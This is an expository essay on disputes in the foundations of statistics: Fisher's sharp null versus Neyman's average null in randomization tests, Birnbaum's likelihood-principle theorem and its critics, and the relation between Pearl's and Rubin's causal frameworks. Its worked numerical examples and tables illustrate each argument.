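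The tests use the same difference between group means but estimate its variance differently. With N₁ treated and N₀ untreated units out of N,

average-null test: variance = s₁²/N₁ + s₀²/N₀,

sharp-null test: variance = N s²/(N₁N₀), approximately,

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances within the two groups and s² is the variance of all the outcomes together. If the treatment works, it pushes the groups apart, and this gap inflates s². In the six-patient sleep trial, each group has a variance of 1, while the six outcomes together have a variance of 3.5. The estimated variance of the 3-hour difference is therefore 0.67 by one formula and 2.33 by the other, which puts the result 3.7 or 2.0 standard errors from zero. (Six patients are too few for either approximation to be trustworthy.)

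In large samples, the sharp-null variance exceeds the average-null variance by about

(1/N₀ − 1/N₁)(S₁² − S₀²) + τ²/N,

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances of all the potential outcomes with and without treatment, and τ is the average effect. With equal groups only τ²/N remains, so the average-null test is more powerful whenever τ is not zero. This holds even if the effect is the same for everyone. Ding also gives a hypothetical trial in which 18 of 32 treated people and 5 of 21 untreated people have the outcome. The p-values are 0.004 for the average null and 0.026 for the sharp null.

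This is mainly a difference in power, though Ding called it a serious logical problem. Failing to reject the sharp null doesn't show that it is true, and a researcher who has rejected the average null can infer that the sharp null is false without a second test. In a published reply to Ding's 2017 paper in *Statistical Science*, R. A. Bailey pointed out that George Barnard had described a similar paradox in a 1955 letter to Fisher. Barnard thought it inevitable whenever there is one test for a wide hypothesis and another for a narrower one.

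A more practical danger arises when the smaller group has the more variable outcomes. Suppose 100 people's weight changes average zero with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and a treatment triples each person's change. The average effect is zero, so the average null is true. If 20 people receive the treatment, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.65 kg, but the sharp-null test uses a value of about 0.40 kg. By the large-sample formulas, it rejects about 22% of the time instead of 5%. The sharp null is false here, so rejecting it is correct, but a researcher who took the result as evidence about the average would be misled.

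### One test for both hypotheses

Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, solve this problem by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard error from the average-null formula, a step called studentizing. The researcher then finds the p-value by reassigning the treatments, as in the sleep trial, but recalculates this ratio each time instead of the plain difference.

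This test is exact for the sharp null at any sample size. In large samples, it also rejects a true average null at no more than the nominal rate. In the weight example, the rejection rate falls from about 22% to about 4%. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* attributes this pair of guarantees to a recent series of papers.

The method needs adapting to more complicated designs. *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) examines experiments that randomize both the buyers and the sellers in a market. It finds that the usual studentization works for a hypothesis about each seller but fails for one about the average over all sellers, and it proposes a different variance formula. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) extends the approach to another family of experiments, where the guarantee for hypotheses about averages again holds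 only in large samples.

*On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves a stronger result for yes-or-no outcomes. If each person has an even chance of treatment, the ordinary sharp-null test is also valid for the average null, at any sample size. The proof covers experiments with two equal groups, with a separate coin toss for each person, and with matched pairs. With unequal chances, doubling the one-sided p-value gives a valid test of whether the average effect is zero or less. The result doesn't extend to all outcomes, since the paper also gives a counterexample with outcomes that take more than two values.

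### Which hypothesis is worth testing

Even when one test serves both hypotheses, researchers still have to decide which one they care about. Senn, a medical statistician, thinks the average null is not sensible. He invites anyone who doubts this to take two treatments known to differ and find a field on which their effects cancel exactly. In a 2013 exchange he added that if two groups of patients each had an average effect of exactly zero, the average effect in a third group drawn at random from both would almost certainly not be exactly zero.

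He was replying to the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman (2013), in *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher*, agrees that Fisher's hypothesis is better for a pure test of no effect, but he rarely wants such a test because he thinks the null is never true outside trivial problems. He wants to estimate the size of an effect, and he finds an average more realistic than a single effect that applies to everybody. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to test or to estimate. Senn's objection is also weaker when the question is one-sided. An average effect of exactly zero is improbable, but a new drug may well be no better on average than the old one, as a commenter on Gelman's post pointed out.

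Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, objects to the usual framing of the dispute. She argues that Fisher usually assumed additivity, not the sharp null, and that he never wrote down potential outcomes. She has never used them either in 40 years of designing experiments. Her plots, animals and students were chosen for convenience, never randomly sampled from a fixed population. She thinks results from them can extend to real farms only if the treatment adds the same amount everywhere on some suitable scale.

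Kempthorne gave an example of the problem with an unsuitable scale. Suppose a treatment adds 5 to the square root of every plot's yield. An experimenter whose plots would otherwise yield 25, 64 and 100 finds that it raises yields by 75 to 125, while another whose plots would otherwise yield 9 to 16 finds that it raises them by 55 to 65. Their results agree only if they report the effect on the square root of yield, which Kempthorne admitted would be hard to explain to a farmer.

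Battey and Edgar (2026), in *Treatment effect*, develop this into a general criticism of average effects. If a drug triples everyone's odds of recovery, a 50% chance of recovering becomes 75% and a 10% chance becomes 25%, so the average gain depends on who is in the trial. They would rather estimate the tripling, which is stable, and try to explain any systematic departure from it. They concede that this requires a model of the outcomes, which may be wrong. Neyman's average needs no such model, but it describes only the people or plots in the experiment.

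In 1952, Kempthorne advised choosing between the two hypotheses according to the purpose of the experiment. He preferred Fisher's for fundamental research, where it matters that a treatment acts differently on different plots, and reserved Neyman's for technological experiments on a particular batch of material.

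## A theorem whose meaning is still disputed: Birnbaum and the likelihood principle

In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published a theorem stating that two principles most frequentists accepted imply a third, the likelihood principle, which is incompatible with most frequentist methods. The proof takes only a few lines, but statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether it is valid and, if so, what follows from it.

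### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. The p-value depends on when the experimenter planned to stop.

- Under a plan to toss twelve times, the results at least as extreme are those with nine or more heads. A fair coin produces them with probability 299/4096, or about 0.073.
- Under a plan to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those that take twelve or more tosses. This happens when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails, which has probability 67/2048, or about 0.033.

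With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the experimenter rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin under one plan but not the other, although the tosses are the same. If θ is the probability of heads, the likelihoods are

twelve tosses: L(θ) = 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³,

third tail: L(θ) = 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³.

The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders of the tosses. There are fewer under the third-tail plan because the last toss has to be a tail. One likelihood is four times the other whatever θ is, so the plan doesn't affect any comparison between values of θ. Under both plans, for example, the data are about 4.8 times as probable if θ = 0.75 as if θ = 0.5.

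The likelihood principle is the claim that all the evidence in the data about a parameter lies in the likelihood function, up to a constant factor. If it is true, the experimenter's plan doesn't affect what the tosses show about the coin. Bayesians who choose their prior without regard to the plan comply automatically, because the 220 or 55 cancels when they update. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (Peña and Berger, 2017) points out that some Bayesians violate the principle by using reference priors, which depend on the design of the experiment. According to *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015), the principle "has few friends", because frequentists have to reject it and Bayesians would rather work with probabilities than with likelihoods alone.

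### The proof

Birnbaum's premises are the sufficiency principle and the conditionality principle.

A summary of the data is sufficient if, once its value is known, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on θ. Under the twelve-toss plan, the number of heads is sufficient, because each of the 220 orders with nine heads is equally probable however biased the coin is. According to the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence about θ if a sufficient summary has the same value for both.

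The conditionality principle comes from an example that David Cox published in 1958. A coin toss decides which of two instruments a scientist will use, one precise and the other crude. Suppose their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1,000, and the scientist gets a reading of 2 when testing whether the true value is zero. The one-sided p-value is about 0.02 for the precise instrument and 0.50 for the crude one. Averaging over the coin toss gives 0.26, which describes neither instrument. A scientist who knows which instrument produced the reading should surely ignore the other, "just as if the other possibility had never existed" (Giere 1977, *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence*). Birnbaum's conditionality principle is that a result carries the same evidence whether or not a lottery chose the experiment.

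Applied to the nine heads and three tails, the proof has four steps.

1. Imagine that a separate, fair coin decides between the twelve-toss plan and the third-tail plan. In this mixture, the observed tosses have probability 110 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the twelve-toss plan and 27.5 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the third-tail plan, half the earlier figures.
2. Define a summary that records the plan and the result in full, except that it gives these two outcomes the same value. Given that value, the probability that the twelve-toss plan produced it is 110/137.5 = 0.8, whatever θ is. The summary is therefore sufficient, so by the sufficiency principle the two outcomes of the mixture carry the same evidence.
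3. By the conditionality principle, each of them carries the same evidence as the same result obtained without the mixture.
4. Nine heads in twelve planned tosses therefore carry the same evidence as a third tail on the twelfth toss.

If Ev stands for the evidence in a result, the argument is a chain of equalities:

Ev(twelve-toss result) = Ev(twelve-toss result in the mixture) = Ev(third-tail result in the mixture) = Ev(third-tail result).

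The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. Birnbaum also proved the converse, that the likelihood principle implies both premises, as Durbin (1970) notes.

This threatened frequentists because either way of reporting the p-values violates one of the principles. In the mixture, a frequentist could report the average of the two p-values, 0.053, for both outcomes. That respects sufficiency but ignores which plan the experimenter followed, which conditionality forbids. Reporting 0.073 or 0.033 according to the plan respects conditionality but violates sufficiency, because two outcomes with the same sufficient summary get different reports. Confidence levels and standard errors have the same problem because they also depend on results that the experiment could have produced but didn't.

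*On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) gives a more alarming example of a stopping rule. A researcher keeps taking measurements and stops only when their mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for significance. Even if the true value is zero, the researcher is certain to reach the threshold eventually. If the researcher stops at the 169th measurement, and a colleague who planned 169 measurements from the start gets the same mean, their likelihoods are proportional. By the likelihood principle, their evidence is therefore equal. Cox thought this example was enough to refute the principle. The Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage accepted the principle and called Birnbaum's paper "a landmark in statistics".

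### Birnbaum's retreat

Birnbaum soon turned against his own conclusion. In his reply to the original discussion of the paper, he already worried about an objection to applying conditionality to imaginary mixtures. By 1968 he found the likelihood principle plausible only when a parameter has just two possible values, fixed in advance. In "Statistical Methods in Scientific Inference", a letter to *Nature*, Birnbaum (1970) wrote that he was "not now among" the modern exponents of likelihood, because someone who looks only at the likelihood can't control how often the data will be seriously misleading, as with the researcher who stops at 1.96. He also rejected the proposed ways of formalising prior information.

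Birnbaum died in 1976, aged 53. His posthumous paper, *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (1977), proposed a replacement that he called the confidence concept. It is a frequentist requirement that a method should rarely find strong evidence for hypothesis H₂ against H₁ when H₁ is true, and should find it much more often when H₂ is true.

Mayo thinks that Birnbaum also came to see a gap in the proof. But his clearest published complaint, in 1975, was about a premise, his "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality", which he blamed for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

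### Narrower premises

Mayo's paper appeared in *Statistical Science* with several replies. In one of them, Dawid (2014) lists three ways to respond to Birnbaum: restrict the premises, accept the conclusion, or look for a fault in the logic. He regards the last as hopeless.

Durbin restricted conditionality. A feature of the data, such as the coin toss that picks the instrument, is ancillary if its probabilities don't depend on θ. Durbin would let statisticians condition on an ancillary feature only if they can work it out from the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary that is still sufficient. In Birnbaum's mixture, that summary has the same value for the two outcomes, so the plan can't be worked out from it, and the proof stops at step 3. The restriction is more than convenient, because Birnbaum discards the plan as irrelevant when he applies sufficiency, then relies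 on it when he applies conditionality. In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed a different restriction, which allows conditioning only on lotteries that are really part of the experiment and so excludes Birnbaum's imaginary coin.

Dawid concedes that restrictions like these are logically sound but thinks they "reek" of being ad hoc. He adds that some unwelcome consequences may remain even with the restrictions, including the irrelevance of the stopping rule. Mayo (2014) reports in *Rejoinder* that Birnbaum had made a similar criticism of Durbin. Birnbaum thought that even the weaker principle implied too much of the likelihood principle to be compatible with standard methods.

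Peña and Berger show how fragile any rule based on ancillary features can be. Suppose two readings are each equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the true value. If they differ, their midpoint is exactly right. If they agree, a guess that the true value lies one unit above them is right half the time. A statistician would want to report 100% confidence when the readings differ and 50% when they agree, rather than the overall 75%. The principle allows this because whether the readings differ is ancillary. But if the probability of a high reading depends even slightly on the true value, whether the readings differ is no longer ancillary and the principle does not apply.

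A frequentist can also reject conditionality for some purposes. In another of Peña and Berger's examples, a factory checks its parts with whichever of two gauges is free, and wants false alarms in at most 5% of all checks. It can detect more faults by allowing the gauges different false-alarm rates that average 5% than by holding each gauge to 5%. The average is what matters to a company that runs the same test thousands of times. This doesn't refute Birnbaum, who was concerned with evidence, but it suggests that Cox's example is less compelling when the aim is to make good decisions in the long run.

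### Evans and the missing hypothesis

In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (2013), Michael Evans, a statistician at Toronto, objects to what the proof assumes about chains of equivalences. He treats each principle as a relation between pairs of results. Such a relation can link a first result to a second, and the second to a third, without linking the first to the third. For example, 3 and 6 share a factor, and so do 6 and 8, but 3 and 8 don't. Extending this relation along chains would link every whole number above 1 to every other, since any x and y both share a factor with xy, and the extended relation would be meaningless.

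Evans shows that sufficiency and conditionality together link some pairs of results with proportional likelihoods only through chains of equivalences. He therefore thinks Birnbaum needed a further hypothesis, that anyone who accepts the two principles must also accept every equivalence that such a chain generates. With that hypothesis, conditionality alone is enough to derive the likelihood principle.

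He gives an example to show why a frequentist might refuse. An experiment produces one of four pairs of digits, and θ is either 1 or 2.

| | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

The first digit is 1 with probability 1/3 whatever θ is, and the second is 1 with probability 1/2, so a statistician may condition on either. Suppose the result is (1,1), which favours θ = 1. If θ is 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate is right half the time among results whose first digit is 1, but only a third of the time among those whose second digit is 1. Conditionality links each analysis to the original experiment, and chaining the two links makes the analyses equivalent. Evans doubts that frequentists would accept this equivalence, because the error rates differ.

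Peña and Berger reply that Birnbaum did not need an extra hypothesis because he wrote his principles as equalities. If the evidence in A equals that in B, and the evidence in B equals that in C, then the evidence in A equals that in C. They also argue that sufficiency is not redundant when conditionality covers only fair-coin mixtures, as it does in the four-step proof.

Their reply seems right about Birnbaum's proof. Evans's example is better read as an argument against conditionality as Birnbaum stated it, which Evans himself says is the problem. He isn't trying to rescue frequentism, since he thinks sound inference needs a prior. In his reply to Mayo, Evans (2014) complains that people have used the theorem to argue against checking whether a model fits the data, although the principles apply only once the model is granted. He hasn't dropped his claim about the missing hypothesis either.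 His lecture slides in *Theory of Statistical Inference* (Evans, 2026) include "Birnbaum's Theorem properly stated".

### Mayo's objection

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that the premises don't imply the likelihood principle. She takes conditionality to include the requirement that anyone who knows which experiment produced the data should use that experiment's error probabilities, not the mixture's. On her reading, sufficiency requires only that the two outcomes get the same answer when analysed as outcomes of the mixture.

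In the coin example, that shared answer is 0.053. A frequentist can accept this and still report 0.073 or 0.033, because conditionality rules out using the mixture's answer. Mayo concludes that one can accept both premises and still reject the likelihood principle. To reach his conclusion, Birnbaum would have to treat 0.053 as equal to both 0.073 and 0.033. His argument is circular if he assumes that such numbers never differ, and its steps contradict each other if he doesn't.

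Dawid answers that this isn't Birnbaum's conditionality. Birnbaum claimed only that the evidence is the same with and without the mixture, and gave no instruction about which analysis to throw away. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle doesn't follow from Mayo's version, but says she is attacking a "straw man".

Peña and Berger trace the difference to what each principle covers. Mayo's sufficiency principle concerns the output of a method, such as a p-value, while her conditionality principle concerns the conclusion a person draws. If both concern the conclusion, someone who concludes 0.073 from one outcome of the mixture and 0.033 from the other has violated sufficiency, and the proof works.

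Mayo also objects that Birnbaum's summary replaces the actual result with one from an experiment that nobody ran. Bjørnstad (2014) replies that the shared value is only a label and could just as well be 3/12, the proportion of tails under both plans. He adds that the likelihood principle is about the evidence in the data at hand, so someone who accepts it can still care how often a method goes wrong over repeated use.

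In her rejoinder, Mayo says she used Birnbaum's own definition, which includes an instruction to ignore the structure of the mixture. She points out that her critics disagree among themselves, since Dawid regards conditionality as an equivalence and Evans doesn't. Two other discussants, Martin and Liu, thought she had resolved the controversy. But Mayo grants that one can view "the premises imply the likelihood principle" as a theorem, and objects that this doesn't establish the likelihood principle itself. That leaves her close to the people who reject a premise. Her argument gives frequentists a good reason not to accept conditionality in the form Birnbaum needed, but it doesn't show that he reasoned badly from it.

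### Is the likelihood principle about likelihoods?

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, criticises the theorem's conclusion, not its proof. He argues that a likelihood is a function of probability distributions, for which θ is only a label. The twelve-toss plan and the third-tail plan involve different sets of distributions, so their likelihoods have different domains and can't be proportional. On this definition, the principle applies only within a single set of distributions, where hardly anyone disputes it. Vos compares the usual version of the principle to a law that treats fifty Canadian dollars and fifty US dollars as the same amount because both are called fifty dollars.

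The difference he has in mind appears in how far the nine heads and three tails are from a fair coin's average. A fair coin gives an average of 6 heads in twelve tosses, with a standard deviation of 1.73, so nine heads are 1.73 standard deviations above average. A fair coin takes an average of 6 tosses to reach its third tail, with a standard deviation of 2.45, so twelve tosses are 2.45 standard deviations above average.

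This is unlikely to persuade a supporter of the principle, because standard deviations are averages over results that didn't occur, and the original dispute is about whether such results matter. Supporters can also say they mean likelihoods written as functions of a shared θ. Vos accepts that this is what they mean and suggests calling the principle the "parameter principle", because the real disagreement is about whether a shared parameter is enough to make two results equivalent.

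### The Lean verification

In September 2026, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, published a version of the theorem that they had verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped them to write the formal proofs. To state the theorem in Lean, they had to make each principle exact:

- Likelihood: the two results have likelihoods that are proportional as functions of θ.
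- Sufficiency: after relabelling, the minimal sufficient statistics of the two experiments have the same distributions, and the observed values match.
- Conditionality: one experiment is what remains of the other after conditioning on the observed value of an ancillary feature. Any ancillary feature counts, whether or not it corresponds to a physical lottery.

A procedure is anything that assigns a set of outputs, such as estimates or p-values, to each result of each experiment. It respects a principle if it gives the same outputs to any two results that the principle links. The main theorem has three parts. The procedures that respect conditionality are exactly those that respect likelihood. All of these also respect sufficiency, but some procedures respect sufficiency and not likelihood, provided θ has at least two possible values and there is at least one possible output. The procedures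 that respect both sufficiency and conditionality are exactly those that respect likelihood, which is Birnbaum's result.

The theorem covers experiments with finitely many possible results and finitely many values of θ. Strictly, this excludes the third-tail plan, which has no upper limit on the number of tosses. The theorem would cover the plan if it ended after at most 1,000 tosses and θ were restricted to a long but finite list of values, and these changes would not alter the probability of the observed result.

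The checked argument reaches the likelihood principle by four uses of conditionality, with no help from sufficiency. One of the paper's examples shows how. Experiment P produces x or y, and x has probability 0.1 if θ = 1 and 0.2 if θ = 2. Experiment Q produces u or v, and u has probability 0.2 or 0.4. The likelihoods of x and u are proportional, but their p-values for testing θ = 1 are 0.1 and 0.2. The authors' recipe adds two invented outcomes, s and t, to each experiment. The resulting probabilities, in thirtieths, are:

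| | x | y | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged P, θ = 1 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Enlarged P, θ = 2 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

| | u | v | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Q, θ = 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Enlarged Q, θ = 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |

In enlarged P, "x or y" has probability 10/30 and "x or s" has probability 15/30, whatever θ is. Conditioning on "x or y" gives back P, and conditioning on "x or s" gives a small experiment in which x has probability 1/15 or 2/15, depending on θ. In enlarged Q, conditioning on "u or v" gives back Q, and conditioning on "u or s" gives the same small experiment, with u in place of x. The chain runs from P to enlarged P, to the small experiment, to enlarged Q, to Q. A procedure that satisfies conditionality must give x and u the same output, so it can't give them p-values of 0.1 and 0.2.

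The computer check shows that the likelihood principle follows from these definitions, so anyone who still rejects the principle has to reject a definition. The check doesn't settle the dispute between Evans and his critics, because the paper also verifies counterparts of all ten of his numbered results, and these are compatible with the theorem. According to the paper, chains become automatic once a single procedure assigns outputs to every result, and the remaining question is whether evidence should be represented that way. Some statisticians think conditioning improves the evidence instead of leaving it equal, which would make the links one-way. The paper leaves that version to future work.

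Lean also can't check whether the formal definition of conditionality is the principle that people accepted when they read Cox's example. Cox's scientist actually tosses a coin and uses one instrument, but nobody runs enlarged P, and "x or s" doesn't correspond to any stage of an actual experiment. Someone can agree that the scientist should ignore the unused instrument and still refuse to condition on an event invented for a proof. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota list as an open question how their definition relates to the forms of conditionality that statisticians use in practice.

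## Translation between frameworks: Pearl's and Rubin's accounts of causation

In 1974 Donald Rubin extended Neyman's potential outcomes from experiments to observational data. Judea Pearl built his account of causation on equations and causal graphs, and presented the graphs to statisticians in a 1995 paper in *Biometrika*. In the interview *Causal Inference* (2022), Pearl recalls that the paper appeared only because Philip Dawid overruled its negative reviewers. He says leading statisticians, including Rubin, dismissed graphs as "non-scientific ad-hockery".

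Pearl has long argued that the two accounts are logically equivalent. He is largely right, but only if one accepts certain assumptions, some of which researchers didn't recognize until they worked out the translation in detail.

### One programme in two languages

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare the frameworks on a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work without help. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 unemployed people:

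| Motivation | Found work, enrolled | Found work, not enrolled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 320 of 400 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 points |
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 10 points |
| Everyone | 360 of 500 (72%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 36 points |

The difference is at most 20 points within either group, but someone who looked only at the bottom row would credit the programme with 36.

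In Rubin's framework, each person's potential outcomes are Y(1), whether they would find work if they enrolled, and Y(0), whether they would if they didn't. Let A be 1 for people who enrol and 0 for the rest, and let L be motivation. The analyst assumes:

- Consistency. The outcome we observe is the potential outcome for the treatment the person received, so Y = Y(A).
- No interference. One person's enrolment doesn't affect another person's outcome.
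- Positivity. At each level of motivation, some people enrol and some don't.
- Ignorability. Among people with the same motivation, enrolment is independent of Y(1) and of Y(0), as if a lottery had decided it.

The 400 motivated people who enrolled are then a fair sample of all 500 motivated people, and likewise for the other three groups. The average treatment effect is the difference within each level of motivation, weighted by how common that level is:

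Σ P(L = l) × [E(Y | A = 1, L = l) − E(Y | A = 0, L = l)] = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points.

Pearl starts from a structural causal model, with one equation for each variable:

L = f_L(ε_L),

A = f_A(L, ε_A),

Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y).

The ε terms, or errors, stand for everything the analyst has left out, and Pearl usually assumes that they are independent of one another. To find out what would happen if everyone enrolled, the analyst replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. Pearl writes this intervention as do(A = 1). The result is correct only if the other equations would still hold if, for example, an official decided who enrols. This assumption is called autonomy. In the example, 60% of people would find work under do(A = 1) and 45% under do(A = 0), so the effect is again 15 percentage points.

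The causal graph for these equations has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation:

L → A, L → Y, A → Y.

A backdoor path is a path between the treatment and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. The only one here is A ← L → Y, and it makes the raw comparison misleading. A set of variables satisfies Pearl's backdoor criterion if it blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that the treatment influences. Motivation meets this criterion, so the analyst may compare people with equal motivation and average the results. Rubin's analyst used the same formula. Wang and colleagues trace it to epidemiological work from 1844. James Robins, an epidemiologist and one of the three authors, derived a much more general version in 1986, which both Pearl and a group of philosophers later rediscovered.

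Both analysts do the same calculations but justify them differently. The one using Rubin's framework asserts ignorability, while the one using Pearl's draws a graph and deduces from it that adjusting for motivation is enough.

### Translating in both directions

Potential outcomes are easy to read off structural equations. Y(a) is the value that the last equation gives when the analyst puts in a for the treatment and leaves everything else about the person as it is:

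Y(a) = f_Y(L, a, ε_Y).

Robins and Thomas Richardson showed how to go the other way. They use more detailed potential outcomes, Y(l, a), which describe what would happen if someone set both a person's motivation and their enrolment. Suppose Maria would find work with high motivation whether or not she enrolled, but with low motivation only if she enrolled. Her four answers are

Y(1, 1) = 1, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 1, Y(0, 0) = 0.

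Let ε_Y be this list, and let f_Y be the rule "look up the entry for the person's motivation and enrolment". This rule is a structural equation, although an uninformative one. We can construct an equation for enrolment in the same way, with ε_A listing what the person would do at each level of motivation. This construction requires potential outcomes for changes in motivation, which a user of Rubin's framework may not want to define.

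A missing arrow also translates into an assumption about potential outcomes. Suppose the city offers places by lottery, and Z records who wins. If Z doesn't appear in the equation for Y, then Y(z, a) = Y(a), so winning affects a person's employment only by changing whether they attend. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.

Ignorability is harder to find in an ordinary causal graph, because the graph contains Y but not Y(1) or Y(0). Richardson and Robins solved this problem in 2013 with single-world intervention graphs, or SWIGs. To make one, the analyst splits the treatment into two nodes. One is A, the person's own choice, which keeps the incoming arrows. The other is a, the value that someone imposes, which keeps the outgoing arrows. Everything downstream of a becomes a potential outcome:

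L → A, L → Y(a), a → Y(a).

The only path from A to Y(a) now runs through L. Comparing people with equal motivation blocks that path, so A is independent of Y(a) given L. This condition is called ignorability, and an analyst who finds it hard to judge in words can check each arrow instead.

The graph is "single-world" because it shows one imposed value at a time. It can show that enrolment is independent of Y(1) and Y(0) separately, but not that it is independent of both jointly.

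### Whether translation amounts to equivalence

In 1998, David Galles and Pearl published axioms for the counterfactuals that structural equations generate, and compared them with the philosopher David Lewis's theory. In Lewis's theory, "if she had enrolled, she would have found work" is true if, among the possible worlds where she enrols, she finds work in those most like ours. Galles and Pearl claimed that structural models without feedback add no restrictions to Lewis's theory, but Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found that such models match only a subclass of Lewis's structures.

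Joseph Halpern had earlier completed the set of axioms, and Pearl takes this as proof that his framework is also equivalent to Rubin's: "A theorem in one is a theorem in the other." So two people who study the same question with the same data and assumptions will get the same answer, whichever framework they use.

Keith Markus objected in 2021 that Pearl had borrowed Rubin's notation and given it his own meaning. Markus argued that this shows at most weak equivalence, which means that each formula in one framework has some interpretation in the other. Strong equivalence would require the two frameworks to express the same thing in different ways. For example, a structural model with independent errors rules out any hidden common cause, but the matching Rubin model may not.

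Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, replies that Markus compares the wrong things. He argues that the question is whether any structural model can represent the situation, and that a model with a two-headed arrow for a possible hidden cause can. Weinberger concedes that the arrow doesn't show whether the analyst believes in the hidden cause or is unsure, and that Rubin's framework has an advantage there. He also agrees with Markus that Pearl had not established strong equivalence.

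Weinberger's test case is a job programme. Suppose it helps volunteers, but people whom officials force to attend resent it and gain nothing. Pearl answers that nobody should then accept a model in which attendance helps everyone. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) notes that he regards consistency as a theorem. For him, any counterexample must therefore show that the model is wrong. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele prefers to treat consistency as an assumption that researchers check case by case. A researcher who has studied only volunteers may have no opinion about people who are forced to attend, but under Pearl's approach she must form one. Weinberger concludes that the two sides disagree about aims and methods, not about facts.

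### When a Rubin model has a structural counterpart

Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, replaced the argument about meaning with a question that has a mathematical answer. They treat a Rubin model as a table that lists each person's potential outcomes, with a probability for each person. They call it representable if some structural causal model gives the same probabilities for all the potential outcomes in the table. Two principles decide whether it is:

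- Composition. If Y would equal y anyway, then forcing it to equal y changes nothing else. Consistency is a special case: someone who attends of her own accord and finds work would also find work if made to attend.
- Reversibility. If forcing Z to equal z would make Y equal y, and forcing Y to equal y would make Z equal z, then Y equals y without any forcing.

Reversibility matters only when there is feedback. Suppose two shops always match each other's prices. If one charges £10, so does the other, and by reversibility £10 must be the price they actually charge. But the same argument shows that they must actually charge £12, so no model that satisfies reversibility can describe these shops.

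A Rubin model may leave some potential outcomes undefined, such as those for a change of gender. Ibeling and Icard prove that a model is representable exactly when all its missing potential outcomes can be filled in so that the completed model satisfies both principles. Pearl's equivalence claim is therefore correct for Rubin models that meet this condition and false for the rest.

Their main theorem explains where the rest come from. Every Rubin model, however badly it violates the two principles, is an abstraction of a representable one, meaning that it results from merging or dropping details in a finer description. Weinberger's job programme fits one of their examples closely. Let X be 0 for someone who stays away, 1 for someone who volunteers and 2 for someone who attends under orders. Anna volunteers and finds work, but would not have found work under orders:

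X = 1, Y = 1, and Y = 0 if X were set to 2.

These facts are compatible with composition. Suppose the researcher records only whether people attended, so that 1 and 2 both become "attended". Anna attended and found work, but she would not have found work if someone had made her attend. Composition therefore fails in the coarser description, although the facts about Anna are the same.

Both sides of the consistency dispute can accept this result. VanderWeele is right that a researcher's variables may violate consistency, and Pearl is right that a better model would satisfy it. But the theorem guarantees only that a finer description exists, and doesn't identify which details the researcher's variables have merged.

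### Assumptions that the translation exposed

Users of Rubin's framework had been relying on composition without always stating it. Suppose a city offers training places by lottery, and some winners don't attend. In 1994 Imbens and Angrist showed how to estimate the effect of training on compliers, the people who attend if they win and don't if they lose. The researcher divides the effect of winning on employment by the effect of winning on attendance. If winning raises employment by 10 percentage points and attendance by 50, training raises employment among compliers by 20 percentage points. Besides the lottery, the method requires the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, the assumption that nobody attends only if they lose.

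Ibeling and Icard show that these assumptions aren't quite enough. They construct a population in which both hold and the formula gives 50 points, but the true effect on compliers is 75. A quarter of the people in it would be jobless if they attended, whether they had won or lost the lottery, but employed if they attended with the lottery result left unspecified. That is absurd, since everyone either wins or loses, and composition rules it out. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had ruled out such cases in 1996 with a principle they presented as a matter of notation.

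The strong assumption in Pearl's framework is that the errors are independent. Statisticians often assume this in a regression without much thought. Wang and colleagues work out what the assumption means in a structural causal model by rebuilding the equations from potential outcomes. If every variable is yes-or-no, each person has seven attributes: L, the two values of A(l) and the four values of Y(l, a). That makes 2⁷ = 128 types of person. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so an analyst who assumes nothing must specify 127 of them.

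| Assumption | Numbers left to specify |
|---|---|
| None | 127 |
| Ignorability, for Y(1) and Y(0) separately | 123 |
| Ignorability, for Y(1) and Y(0) as a pair | 121 |
| Independent errors | 19 |

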